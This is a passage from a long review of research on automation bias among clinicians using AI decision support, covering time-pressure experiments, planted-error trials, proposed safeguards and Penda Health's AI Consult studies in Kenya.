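Following the AI more readily under time pressure was a reasonable strategy overall. Among people who saw the suggestion at the start, the timer cut the average time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41, while their score fell only from 77% to 74%. People with no AI also sped up, but their score fell from 66% to 51%. Having the AI therefore prevented most of the drop in score that hurrying would have caused, but people also accepted more of its mistakes. Whether that trade-off is good in medicine depends on which mistakes they accept,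 because an average score counts a missed cancer the same as an unnecessary blood test.

In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. The timers did not significantly increase overreliance, but people who had worked with them kept working fast once they were gone. In the pathology experiment, everyone also worked both with and without a countdown. If participants who started with the countdown kept hurrying without it, the experiment would have underestimated the effect of time pressure.

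Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that people changed their answers more often when they had less time to look at the evidence. They showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After answering, participants saw the result from a face-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer. They changed it in 17.7% of cases after a two-second look and 14.8% after ten seconds.

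Part of that increase was almost automatic, because people who had only two seconds made more mistakes at first. They therefore disagreed more often with a system that was usually right, and had more reason to switch. Their final accuracy was 77.6%, close to the 79.8% of people who had ten seconds, but both groups would have done better by accepting the system's verdict every time.

When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 44% after a two-second look and by 31% after a ten-second one. The difference was not statistically significant, and each person saw only two system errors at each time limit, so the experiment was too small to settle whether time pressure increases overreliance, which is the most important question for safety. Participants who had described a correct first answer as a guess changed it to match the system's error 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for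 those who had been certain.

### Less time to look, or less time to reconsider

Results may differ between experiments partly because researchers limited the time for different parts of the task. Hua and colleagues limited how long people could look at the faces, but not how long they could consider the system's advice. Under those conditions, people have a weak opinion of their own and plenty of time to change it, so they would probably rely more on the advice.

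Cutting the time people have to reconsider a first decision tends to have the opposite effect. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people made a first decision, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer. Less time to study the case had no consistent effect on reliance, but less time to respond to the recommendation usually reduced it. Mastrianni and colleagues summarise work by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further from wrong predictions. Both results fit anchoring, since people with less time stayed closer to the first answer, whether it was their own or the AI's.

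The two older automation studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite have conflicting results. Rice and colleagues (2008) found more reliance under time pressure, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found less. Differences in the tasks and in the timing of the advice may also explain this conflict, but nobody has tested this by varying both in a single experiment with clinicians.

The GP whose patient has a sore knee has had no chance to assess his cancer risk herself, so she may rely on the 3% on the screen. But she also has very little time to think about the figure and has spent four minutes forming a view of a different problem, so she may disregard it. The experiments give no firm basis for predicting which influence would be stronger.

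### How a countdown differs from a full waiting room

A countdown on each case is a convenient way to create time pressure, but it doesn't let clinicians move time between cases as they can at work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' deadlines come from the number of specimens waiting, not from a timer on each one. A pathologist with 40 slides to read before lunch can spend five seconds on an easy one and two minutes on a hard one. Similarly, a GP can let one appointment overrun and try to make up the time later. Clinicians with this freedom may protect the decisions they think are risky, but they may also misjudge which decisions are risky. Experiments with a fixed countdown can't show either effect because they prevent clinicians from reallocating their time.

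Most of these experiments also make it hard to ignore the algorithm. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate was on the screen while participants worked out their own, and they had no other task. A GP can close a prompt and carry on with the consultation. If haste mainly makes clinicians stop looking at suggestions, experiments that make suggestions hard to ignore will miss much of the effect. Neglect was most obvious in the trauma study, probably partly because participants could move on before the recommendation arrived.

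A pathologist can check an AI's estimate of tumour cells by looking at the image again, because it contains everything needed for the estimate, whereas a GP checking a cancer prompt has to ask questions, examine the patient and read old letters. A ten-second limit on looking at an image may therefore do much less damage than a ten-minute limit on all of those tasks. Rosbach and colleagues also did not give participants the clinical background that pathologists normally have, and they warn that participants may have worked less carefully than they would with real samples.

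The samples are also small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in negative consultations from 7% to 10%, an experiment would need about 1,350 decisions in each condition, nearly five times as many as the pathology experiment had. If each clinician judged ten cases with a time limit and ten without, the experiment would need about 135 clinicians, and more if some were consistently more prone to follow bad advice than others.

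### Experiments with GPs

For her doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) designed an experiment in which GPs would write prescriptions for 20 imaginary patients, see advice from simulated software and decide whether to change their answers. Half the GPs were to work under time pressure. Goddard calculated that she needed at least 72 participants, but only 26 took part, despite the offer of a prize draw and a charity donation, and she dropped the time-pressure comparison.

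More recent experiments with GPs have measured time without limiting it. In the newest, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors from Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, chosen at random, an LLM-based assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The cases were deliberately difficult, and doctors could submit up to three diagnoses for each. The correct diagnosis was among them in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

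Using the assistant lengthened the average consultation from 329 seconds to 364, an increase of 10.7%. Cusacovich and colleagues also tested whether the assistant helped less when a doctor had seen more simulated patients in the previous two hours. It appeared to, but the evidence was inconclusive (p = 0.08). The researchers did not assign the workloads, so doctors who did many cases in a row may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to fatigue or haste.

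Software can sometimes save time. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, a randomised study, GPs reached decisions 12% faster with AI support, though this saved only about ten seconds. They were faster even though they had more to read and had to confirm the software's assessment. The Indonesian GPs were judging a single risk, whereas the Spanish doctors had a list of possible diagnoses that kept changing while they talked to the patient.

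A better diagnosis is worth an extra 35 seconds if the doctor has the time. In a ten-minute appointment that is already full, she would have to take that time from something else, such as a question, part of the examination or her notes. The Spanish doctors had no patients waiting, so their results do not show what they would have cut.

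## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

Most experiments on automation bias vary the advice clinicians receive but not the time they have, so they do not show the effect of time pressure. Researchers write cases with known answers, show clinicians a suggestion for each, deliberately make some suggestions wrong and count how many clinicians follow the wrong ones. The results show how readily clinicians accept bad advice under test conditions, and whether training or better design makes them more careful.

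A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as a software assistant may have reached it alone. In simulated consultations that Cusacovich and colleagues ran in Madrid, doctors' diagnoses matched a wrong suggestion from the assistant in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors working without the assistant gave the matching wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). Only the difference between these rates could be due to the assistant, and it was not statistically significant.

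### Results from before LLMs

In a 2012 review of the field, Goddard and two colleagues put the rate of negative consultations at 6% to 11% of cases. The rate among Rosbach's pathologists, about 7%, falls within that range. Across experiments of that period, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. A clinician who would be wrong in 20% of cases without advice would therefore be wrong in about 25% with wrong advice.

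Some later experiments found much larger effects. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study, asked 50 GPs to diagnose skin lesions and then showed them a fictitious AI's opinion. When the AI was right about everyday cases, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. When it was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29. The GPs' confidence rose by 5.7 points after the wrong advice.

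Correct advice on everyday cases added 13.2 points to diagnostic accuracy and wrong advice took away 24, so an AI could be wrong in roughly 35% of cases before it did more harm than good. For management plans, where correct advice added only 7.6 points, the limit is about 21%. Many tools are wrong less often than that, though one missed melanoma may outweigh many harmless moles correctly left alone.

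Radiologists can be misled just as easily. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct ratings when it was wrong (%) |
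|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The drop in accuracy overstates the harm from bad advice, because it is measured against the radiologists' accuracy with correct suggestions, which had probably helped them.

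Jabbour and colleagues (2023) had a better baseline, because they also measured clinicians' accuracy without AI. They gave hospital clinicians in 13 American states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Some cases came with predictions from a systematically biased AI. The physician Bihorac (2026) reports in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* that accuracy among 457 clinicians fell 11.3 points from the unaided level, to 61.7%, when they saw the biased predictions. Accuracy recovered little when the clinicians also saw highlights of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

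### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

A trial in Pakistan included the case of a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that grew worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that affects the connection between nerves and muscles. The researchers had planted an error in ChatGPT's advice, which gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that did not appear in the case.

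Ihsan Qazi and colleagues report the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Three doctors who did not know each participant's group marked the answers for the quality of the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

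The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the error-free group.

The average gap of 14 points understates the effect in the misleading cases, because half the recommendations given to the flawed-advice group were sound. If the sound ones did no damage, the whole gap came from three of the six cases, where it would have been about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

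Like the mammography experiment, the trial compared wrong advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so it does not show that these physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. It is strong evidence, however, that they failed to filter out its errors. In the myasthenia case, the antibody result was available, so a physician who accepted the AI's diagnosis showed automation bias even under the strict definition of Jovchevski and colleagues, which requires contrary evidence that the person could have recognised.

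The physicians had 75 minutes for six cases, an average of 12.5 minutes each, which is close to the length of a British GP appointment. But they had no patient to examine, no notes to type and no other patients waiting.

Experiments like this one also include far more errors than a tool in a clinic should produce. Half the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, as were 12 of the 40 later suggestions in the mammography study. Frequent errors may make participants more wary, so clinicians using a good tool might miss a larger share of its errors, though they would see far fewer. The results are better evidence of how clinicians respond to a particular wrong suggestion than of how many patients such errors would harm.

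### Seeing that the AI is wrong

A clinician who cannot check a suggestion when it appears might still learn from experience that the software is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

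Patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

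| Drug | AI's label | Patients treated (%) | Physicians' rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | High sensitivity | 89 | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective | Low sensitivity | 56 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | High sensitivity | 78 | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Low sensitivity | 37 | 47.2 | 0 |

With the effective drug, the label led physicians to leave about ten more patients untreated in the low-sensitivity group than in the high-sensitivity group. Going untreated lowered each patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about five fewer of the 30 would have recovered.

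Following the AI also left physicians with less evidence that it was wrong. A physician who treats 89% of 30 patients sees only about three who go without the drug, too few to tell how many would have recovered anyway. Physicians in the low-sensitivity group left about 13 untreated, and their rating of the effective drug was almost exactly right. But a lack of comparisons does not fully explain the errors. With the useless drug, physicians in the low-sensitivity group left about 19 of 30 patients untreated and saw them recover as often as the treated ones, yet still rated the drug 47 out of 100. The high-sensitivity group's ratings were close to 70 in both experiments, which suggests that many physicians simply reported how often treated patients got better.

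Scepticism about AI did little to protect physicians from wrong advice. In the first experiment, neither their general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability significantly affected which patients they treated.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been behaving sensibly. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental, and doctors are trained to respect established classifications. These reasons justify the first few decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. Learning is harder in a real clinic, where a GP who declines to offer a treatment may not find out what happened to the patient for months, if ever, and will have seen hundreds of other people in the meantime.

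### Replies that the AI has already written

When an LLM drafts a reply to a patient's message, the doctor's job is to correct it and send it, so the draft acts as a default. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 primary care doctors, who answered messages in a simulated patient record. Four of the AI's drafts contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two thirds of the errors on average, and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

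The AI probably caused nearly all the mistakes here. Two doctors can easily reach the same wrong diagnosis independently, but a doctor writing her own reply is unlikely to invent the particular false statement the researchers put in a draft. As with other defaults, an unchanged draft does not show whether the doctor read it.

Good writing may make such errors harder to notice. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* for drafting patient messages describes a study in which Kaur and colleagues compared ten replies from GPT-3.5 with ten from doctors. Health professionals rated the AI's replies significantly more empathetic and readable, but not significantly more accurate. A doctor skimming for clumsy or unkind wording would find little to correct and could miss a wrong dose.

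### Clinicians who resist

Intensive care doctors have done better at spotting dangerous advice. Researchers at Imperial College London put them in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure for the next hour. The doctor then saw a safe or unsafe recommendation from an AI and could revise the prescription. Doctors looked longer at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) extended the work to 38 doctors, who tended to reject the unsafe advice.

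Several features of the task could have helped the doctors. They had examined the patient and committed to a prescription before they saw the AI's recommendation. They also knew the subject well, and a dangerous dose of a familiar drug is easier to recognise than a plausible but wrong diagnosis. When the research team tried out the cases on other doctors, 93% of those doctors' judgements about which advice was unsafe matched the team's.

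Primary care physicians also resisted bad advice in a recent experiment on skin disease. Xu and colleagues (2026) tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, with an AI that explained its diagnoses in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead researcher's department, reports that the explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong answer. Medical students deferred to errors more than physicians did.

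That is hard to reconcile with the 24-point fall among GPs in the 2021 pilot, which also concerned skin. Differences in the cases, the doctors' experience or the believability of the AI's errors could each explain the discrepancy. The newer study deserves more weight because it is much larger, though only part of its sample was physicians. Those physicians still deferred noticeably more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, so the study does not prove that physicians are immune.

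Clinicians who resist good advice lose its benefit. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and that AI assistance did not improve their diagnoses overall. ACP Hospitalist's *When AI plays doctor* (2025) quotes their conclusion that, unless this changes, hospitals should assign cases "to humans or to AI, but rarely to AI assisted humans."

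Underreliance and overreliance can come from the same habit. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, the AI's estimate is 60%, and she moves 0.4 of the way towards it, to 36%. She has moved too little if 60% was the better estimate, and too far if 20% was. A clinician who gives all advice the same moderate weight will make both mistakes. Telling her to trust the software either more or less will reduce one mistake only by increasing the other, so she needs a way to tell good advice from bad.

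It is also unclear how much of what researchers call automation bias is specific to machines, and how much is an ordinary willingness to take advice. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine specialists rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human consultant's, and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. In an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (2021), inaccurate advice about chest X-rays made physicians less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a person.

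### Training

A course on AI is the easiest remedy for hospitals to adopt, but the trial in Pakistan gives them reason not to expect too much of it. Each doctor spent 20 hours on the course, the equivalent of 120 ten-minute appointments, and they still scored far lower when the advice was flawed. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much worse they would have done without it.

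*Do as AI say* suggests training clinicians on a library of test cases chosen to show where a particular tool succeeds and fails. This might help them decide which answers to check, whereas a general warning that LLMs make mistakes does not help them identify the mistaken ones. They would have to repeat the training whenever the developer changed the model, which for LLMs may be several times a year.

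### Explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes the argument for explanations, which is that a doctor who can read why the AI favours a diagnosis can understand and verify its reasoning. Experiments with clinicians give this limited support. In the intensive care study, doctors gave the explanations no more attention when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. The highlighted X-rays in Jabbour's experiment showed which part of the image the model had used, but this gave little help to a clinician who did not know how to read that part.

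Explanations seem more useful for helping doctors accept correct advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), the doctors who benefited worked in internal and emergency medicine and did not specialize in reading X-rays. The radiologists were already highly accurate on most of the cases, so they had little room to improve. The researchers analyzed only six cases and recruited 117 non-radiologists and 106 radiologists, short of their target of 128 each, so they could have missed small effects.

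An explanation saves checking time only if it points to something the clinician can verify quickly. The false diagnosis in the myasthenia case rested on a muscle test, but a glance at the case would have shown that it included no such test. An explanation that describes the general features of the disease adds reading without giving the clinician anything to check. None of these experiments shows how many minutes reading explanations would add to a consultation.

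### Recording one's own view first

Several experiments have asked clinicians to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Xu's finding that physicians deferred more when the AI answered first supports this approach. So does Swaroop's puzzle experiment, in which people who were timed followed fewer bad suggestions if they had to answer first. In a review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, W. Michael Brode recommends that doctors form an assessment before they consult an AI and that developers build this step into their software.

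Two recent trials found no clear benefit from having doctors give their opinion before the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), Everett and colleagues had 70 American physicians work through written cases, with the AI giving either the first opinion or the second. According to Bihorac, average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial could not show whether going first protects doctors from bad advice.

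A trial with a failing AI came closer to doing so. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker and colleagues asked 48 physicians to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal while the AI became steadily less reliable. Some saw its recommendation at once. Others first gave their own classification and their confidence in it, then heard the same sound again with the AI's recommendation. Giving their own classification first did not make them more accurate overall. All the physicians could check by replaying each sound as often as they liked.

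Writing down an answer before seeing the advice may fail because a clinician who is unsure of her answer has little reason to stick to it. Heart sounds are difficult to judge, and writing down a guess does not make a clinician more certain of it. If this is the reason, answering first would protect clinicians best on subjects they know well, which fits the results from intensive care.

A clinician who shows her answer to the AI may also influence its answer. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from Everett's trial, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when it had been given them, and in 3% when it had not. A doctor who reads such a list may feel that a second opinion has confirmed hers when the AI has partly copied it. Bihorac proposes that the doctor and the AI each record an impression before either sees the other's. Even in Everett's trial,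 six of the physicians told to go first did not fully follow the procedure. Some pasted in the case without their own answers.

An AI can also prompt the clinician to think by asking questions and withholding the answer. Fan and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of AI with 389 medical students in China and tested them on one difficult case a week after taking the tools away. Among students who had started with an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning, 24.6% diagnosed the case correctly, compared with 14.4% of those who could request answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The study measured what students had learned, not whether they would have rejected bad advice, and a GP with four minutes left may not want to work through an AI's questions.

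### Pauses and warnings

Software can also force a delay before it shows its suggestion. The best-known test of this involved members of the public rather than clinicians. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked them to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI, and tried several ways of making them think, including a 30-second wait. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation straight away, but people liked them least.

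A 30-second delay applies to every suggestion, right or wrong. The clinician in the earlier example, who receives 30 suggestions a day, would lose 15 minutes, or one and a half appointments. If the pause led her to catch half the errors, a generous assumption, she would spend 20 minutes waiting for each error she caught when 5% of suggestions were wrong, and 100 minutes when 1% were. Asking her to type her own answer first would add about as much time to her day if each answer also took 30 seconds, but the trials of that remedy do not report how long it takes.

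Warnings that single out doubtful suggestions should take much less time. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs from different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

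That is the most promising result for a busy clinic, because a coloured light takes a second to read and shows the doctor where to focus her checking. The trial does not separate the effects of the lights and the general accuracy figure, and the true benefit could be small. The physicians may also have shifted their trust from one AI to three others without checking more carefully themselves.

Planted errors may also make the method look better than it is. The researchers altered ChatGPT's advice to make it wrong, and other LLMs can probably spot such alterations more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If all the models misread an unusual case in the same way, the light will be green, and a hurried doctor will have even less reason to check the advice.

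## Trials of decision support in working clinics

In a working clinic, researchers can compare clinicians who have the software with clinicians who do not, while both groups treat real patients at their usual pace. The trials below show what busy clinicians do with an algorithm's advice when they are free to ignore it. None of the trials varied the length of appointments, so they do not measure the effect of time pressure directly.

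The most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, a private company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients usually see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers complete three years of study and a supervised year in practice, after which they can diagnose, prescribe and refer independently. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

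### How AI Consult works

Penda's first LLM tool, introduced in February 2024, ran only on request. The clinician pressed a button in the patient record, chose a type of feedback and read the answer. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians rated about a third of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. But they often did not use the tool when a case looked familiar, and a tool that runs only on request cannot help a clinician who is confident but wrong. In 61% of requests, clinicians chose a summary of a paragraph or less, an option Penda had added after they said the full answers were too long for a busy clinic.

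The second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, checks every visit without waiting for a request. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

1. The clinician types her notes as usual. Each time she leaves one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends what she has written so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o.
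2. The model also receives a summary of relevant guidelines, a description of Penda's clinics and examples of serious and minor problems. It returns a colour, a reason for the colour and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds.
3. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and appears as a pop-up, which she must acknowledge before she can continue.
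4. She can then change her plan or leave it as it is. If she changes it, the model checks the new version and may return a different colour.

Njeri describes a visit in which a yellow alert helped. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, but the alert flagged his fast heart rate and recommended a heart check. She could have ignored it and sent him home, but she listened to his heart, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

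Much of the design work concerned timing. Penda considered running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Testers who saw nothing on the screen waited in case a warning was coming, so Penda added the green tick. It also chose GPT-4o over slower models because late advice was of little use. Early versions produced too many red alerts about details missing from the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold to keep clinicians from ignoring red alerts altogether.

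### The 2025 rollout

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to clinicians with the tool with 18,990 visits to clinicians without it. The model also ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

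February was a trial period with training but little further encouragement. From March, managers pushed clinicians to use the tool. The table shows how much less often the reviewers found errors by clinicians who had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction before March (%) | Reduction from March (%) |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17 | 32 |
| Tests | 14 | 10 |
| Diagnosis | 6 | 16 |
| Treatment | 4 | 13 |

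The early reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could easily be due to chance, but the later ones were statistically significant. From March, the tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. This was a 13% reduction, which implies that reviewers found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. These high rates partly reflect a demanding standard. When two reviewers rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only modestly more often than they would have by chance.

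The reviewers also saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians for missing details, and by the end of the study those who had it wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. A fuller note can make the same care look better, which may explain why the largest improvement was in recorded histories. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the reviewers. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Penda had these reports for fewer than 40% of visits.

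Notes were better with the tool, but visits were longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Visits in which the model ran only a few times were about equally long in both groups, and the gap widened as the model ran more often, which suggests that clinicians were spending the extra time on the tool's feedback. If every visit grew by 3.4 minutes, a clinician who saw 20 patients would finish more than an hour later.

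### Ranking clinicians by the alerts they left in red

Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the model's last response on any part of the record was red. At the start, this happened in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were resolving hardly any more problems than those who could not. Managers reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound and concluded that clinicians were often not acting on them.

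Some clinicians may not have seen the alerts in time. The system slowed down when many people used it at once, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicines. One infant who died during this period had come to a Penda clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model produced several red alerts advising the clinician to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably and the software did not record who had acknowledged them.

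In March, respected colleagues began coaching clinicians in each clinic. Managers tracked how often each clinician left visits in red, told them their rate and which tenth of their peers they ranked in, and praised those who used the tool well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Penda's engineers had also made the tool faster and more reliable, so the study cannot show how much of the fall was due to the ranking.

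There is a good case for calling this quality improvement. The colours were related to the quality of care. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red response on treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow and 34% of those that ended with green. Clinicians also seemed to learn. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among those with the tool and did not fall in the other group. Clinicians with the tool may have been giving better care from the start of the visit, though they could also have learned what to write to avoid red responses.

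The rate measures agreement with the software, and the software is sometimes wrong. Among visits that ended with a red response on the diagnosis, reviewers found a diagnostic error in only 46%. In the other visits, overruling the model for a good reason would have lowered a clinician's ranking as much as closing the pop-up without reading it. One clinician told the researchers that the tool flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down, so the easiest way for that clinician to improve their rank would be to prescribe tablets.

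By the end of the study, the best-ranked tenth of clinicians left no visits in red. Anyone who did that over hundreds of visits would probably have followed some bad advice or found wording that cleared the red rating. Ranking clinicians by tenths also puts some of them in the bottom tenth even if everyone practises well.

How managers use the ranking determines whether it puts undue pressure on clinicians' judgement. Korom and colleagues note that a high rate can mean that a clinician did not see the alerts, did not read them or deliberately rejected them. Coaching is a sensible response to the first two, but for the third, a manager needs to know whether the clinician was right. Clinicians could record a short reason for each refusal, and a colleague could check a sample and remove the justified refusals from the count. A clinician who saw 40 patients a day and left 20% of visits in red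 would write eight reasons a day, which would take four minutes at 30 seconds each. Without such a check, a clinician who is short of time and worried about her rank has reason to give in to an alert she thinks is wrong.

### The randomised trial

Four days after the rollout study ended, a team that included three of its researchers began a randomised trial at Penda's 16 clinics. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The researchers added no incentives to use the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, although OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

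The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as having failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or hospital care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish a benefit.

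The trial was too small to detect a modest reduction in the failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues had chosen its size on the assumption that the tool would halve that rate from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect when most patients recover anyway. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

As in the rollout, clinicians who had the tool wrote better notes. Reviewers who examined 2,000 visits found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But when the researchers counted decisions such as antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs and new diagnoses of high blood pressure, they found no clear improvement. In some visits, therefore, the notes may have improved while the care stayed much the same.

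The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, whereas the tool added 3.4 minutes in the rollout. The results may differ because managers in the rollout pressed clinicians to clear red alerts, or because the two studies measured the length of a visit differently. If the first explanation is right, acting on the alerts took the extra 3.4 minutes, and clinicians who were not under pressure chose not to spend that time.

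Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham press release *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that AI can fit into clinical work without undermining clinicians' autonomy. The trial supports the narrower claim that clinicians were free to overrule the tool and frequently did. The researchers did not measure whether clinicians had formed their own view of the patient before seeing the tool's comments.

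### Why the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

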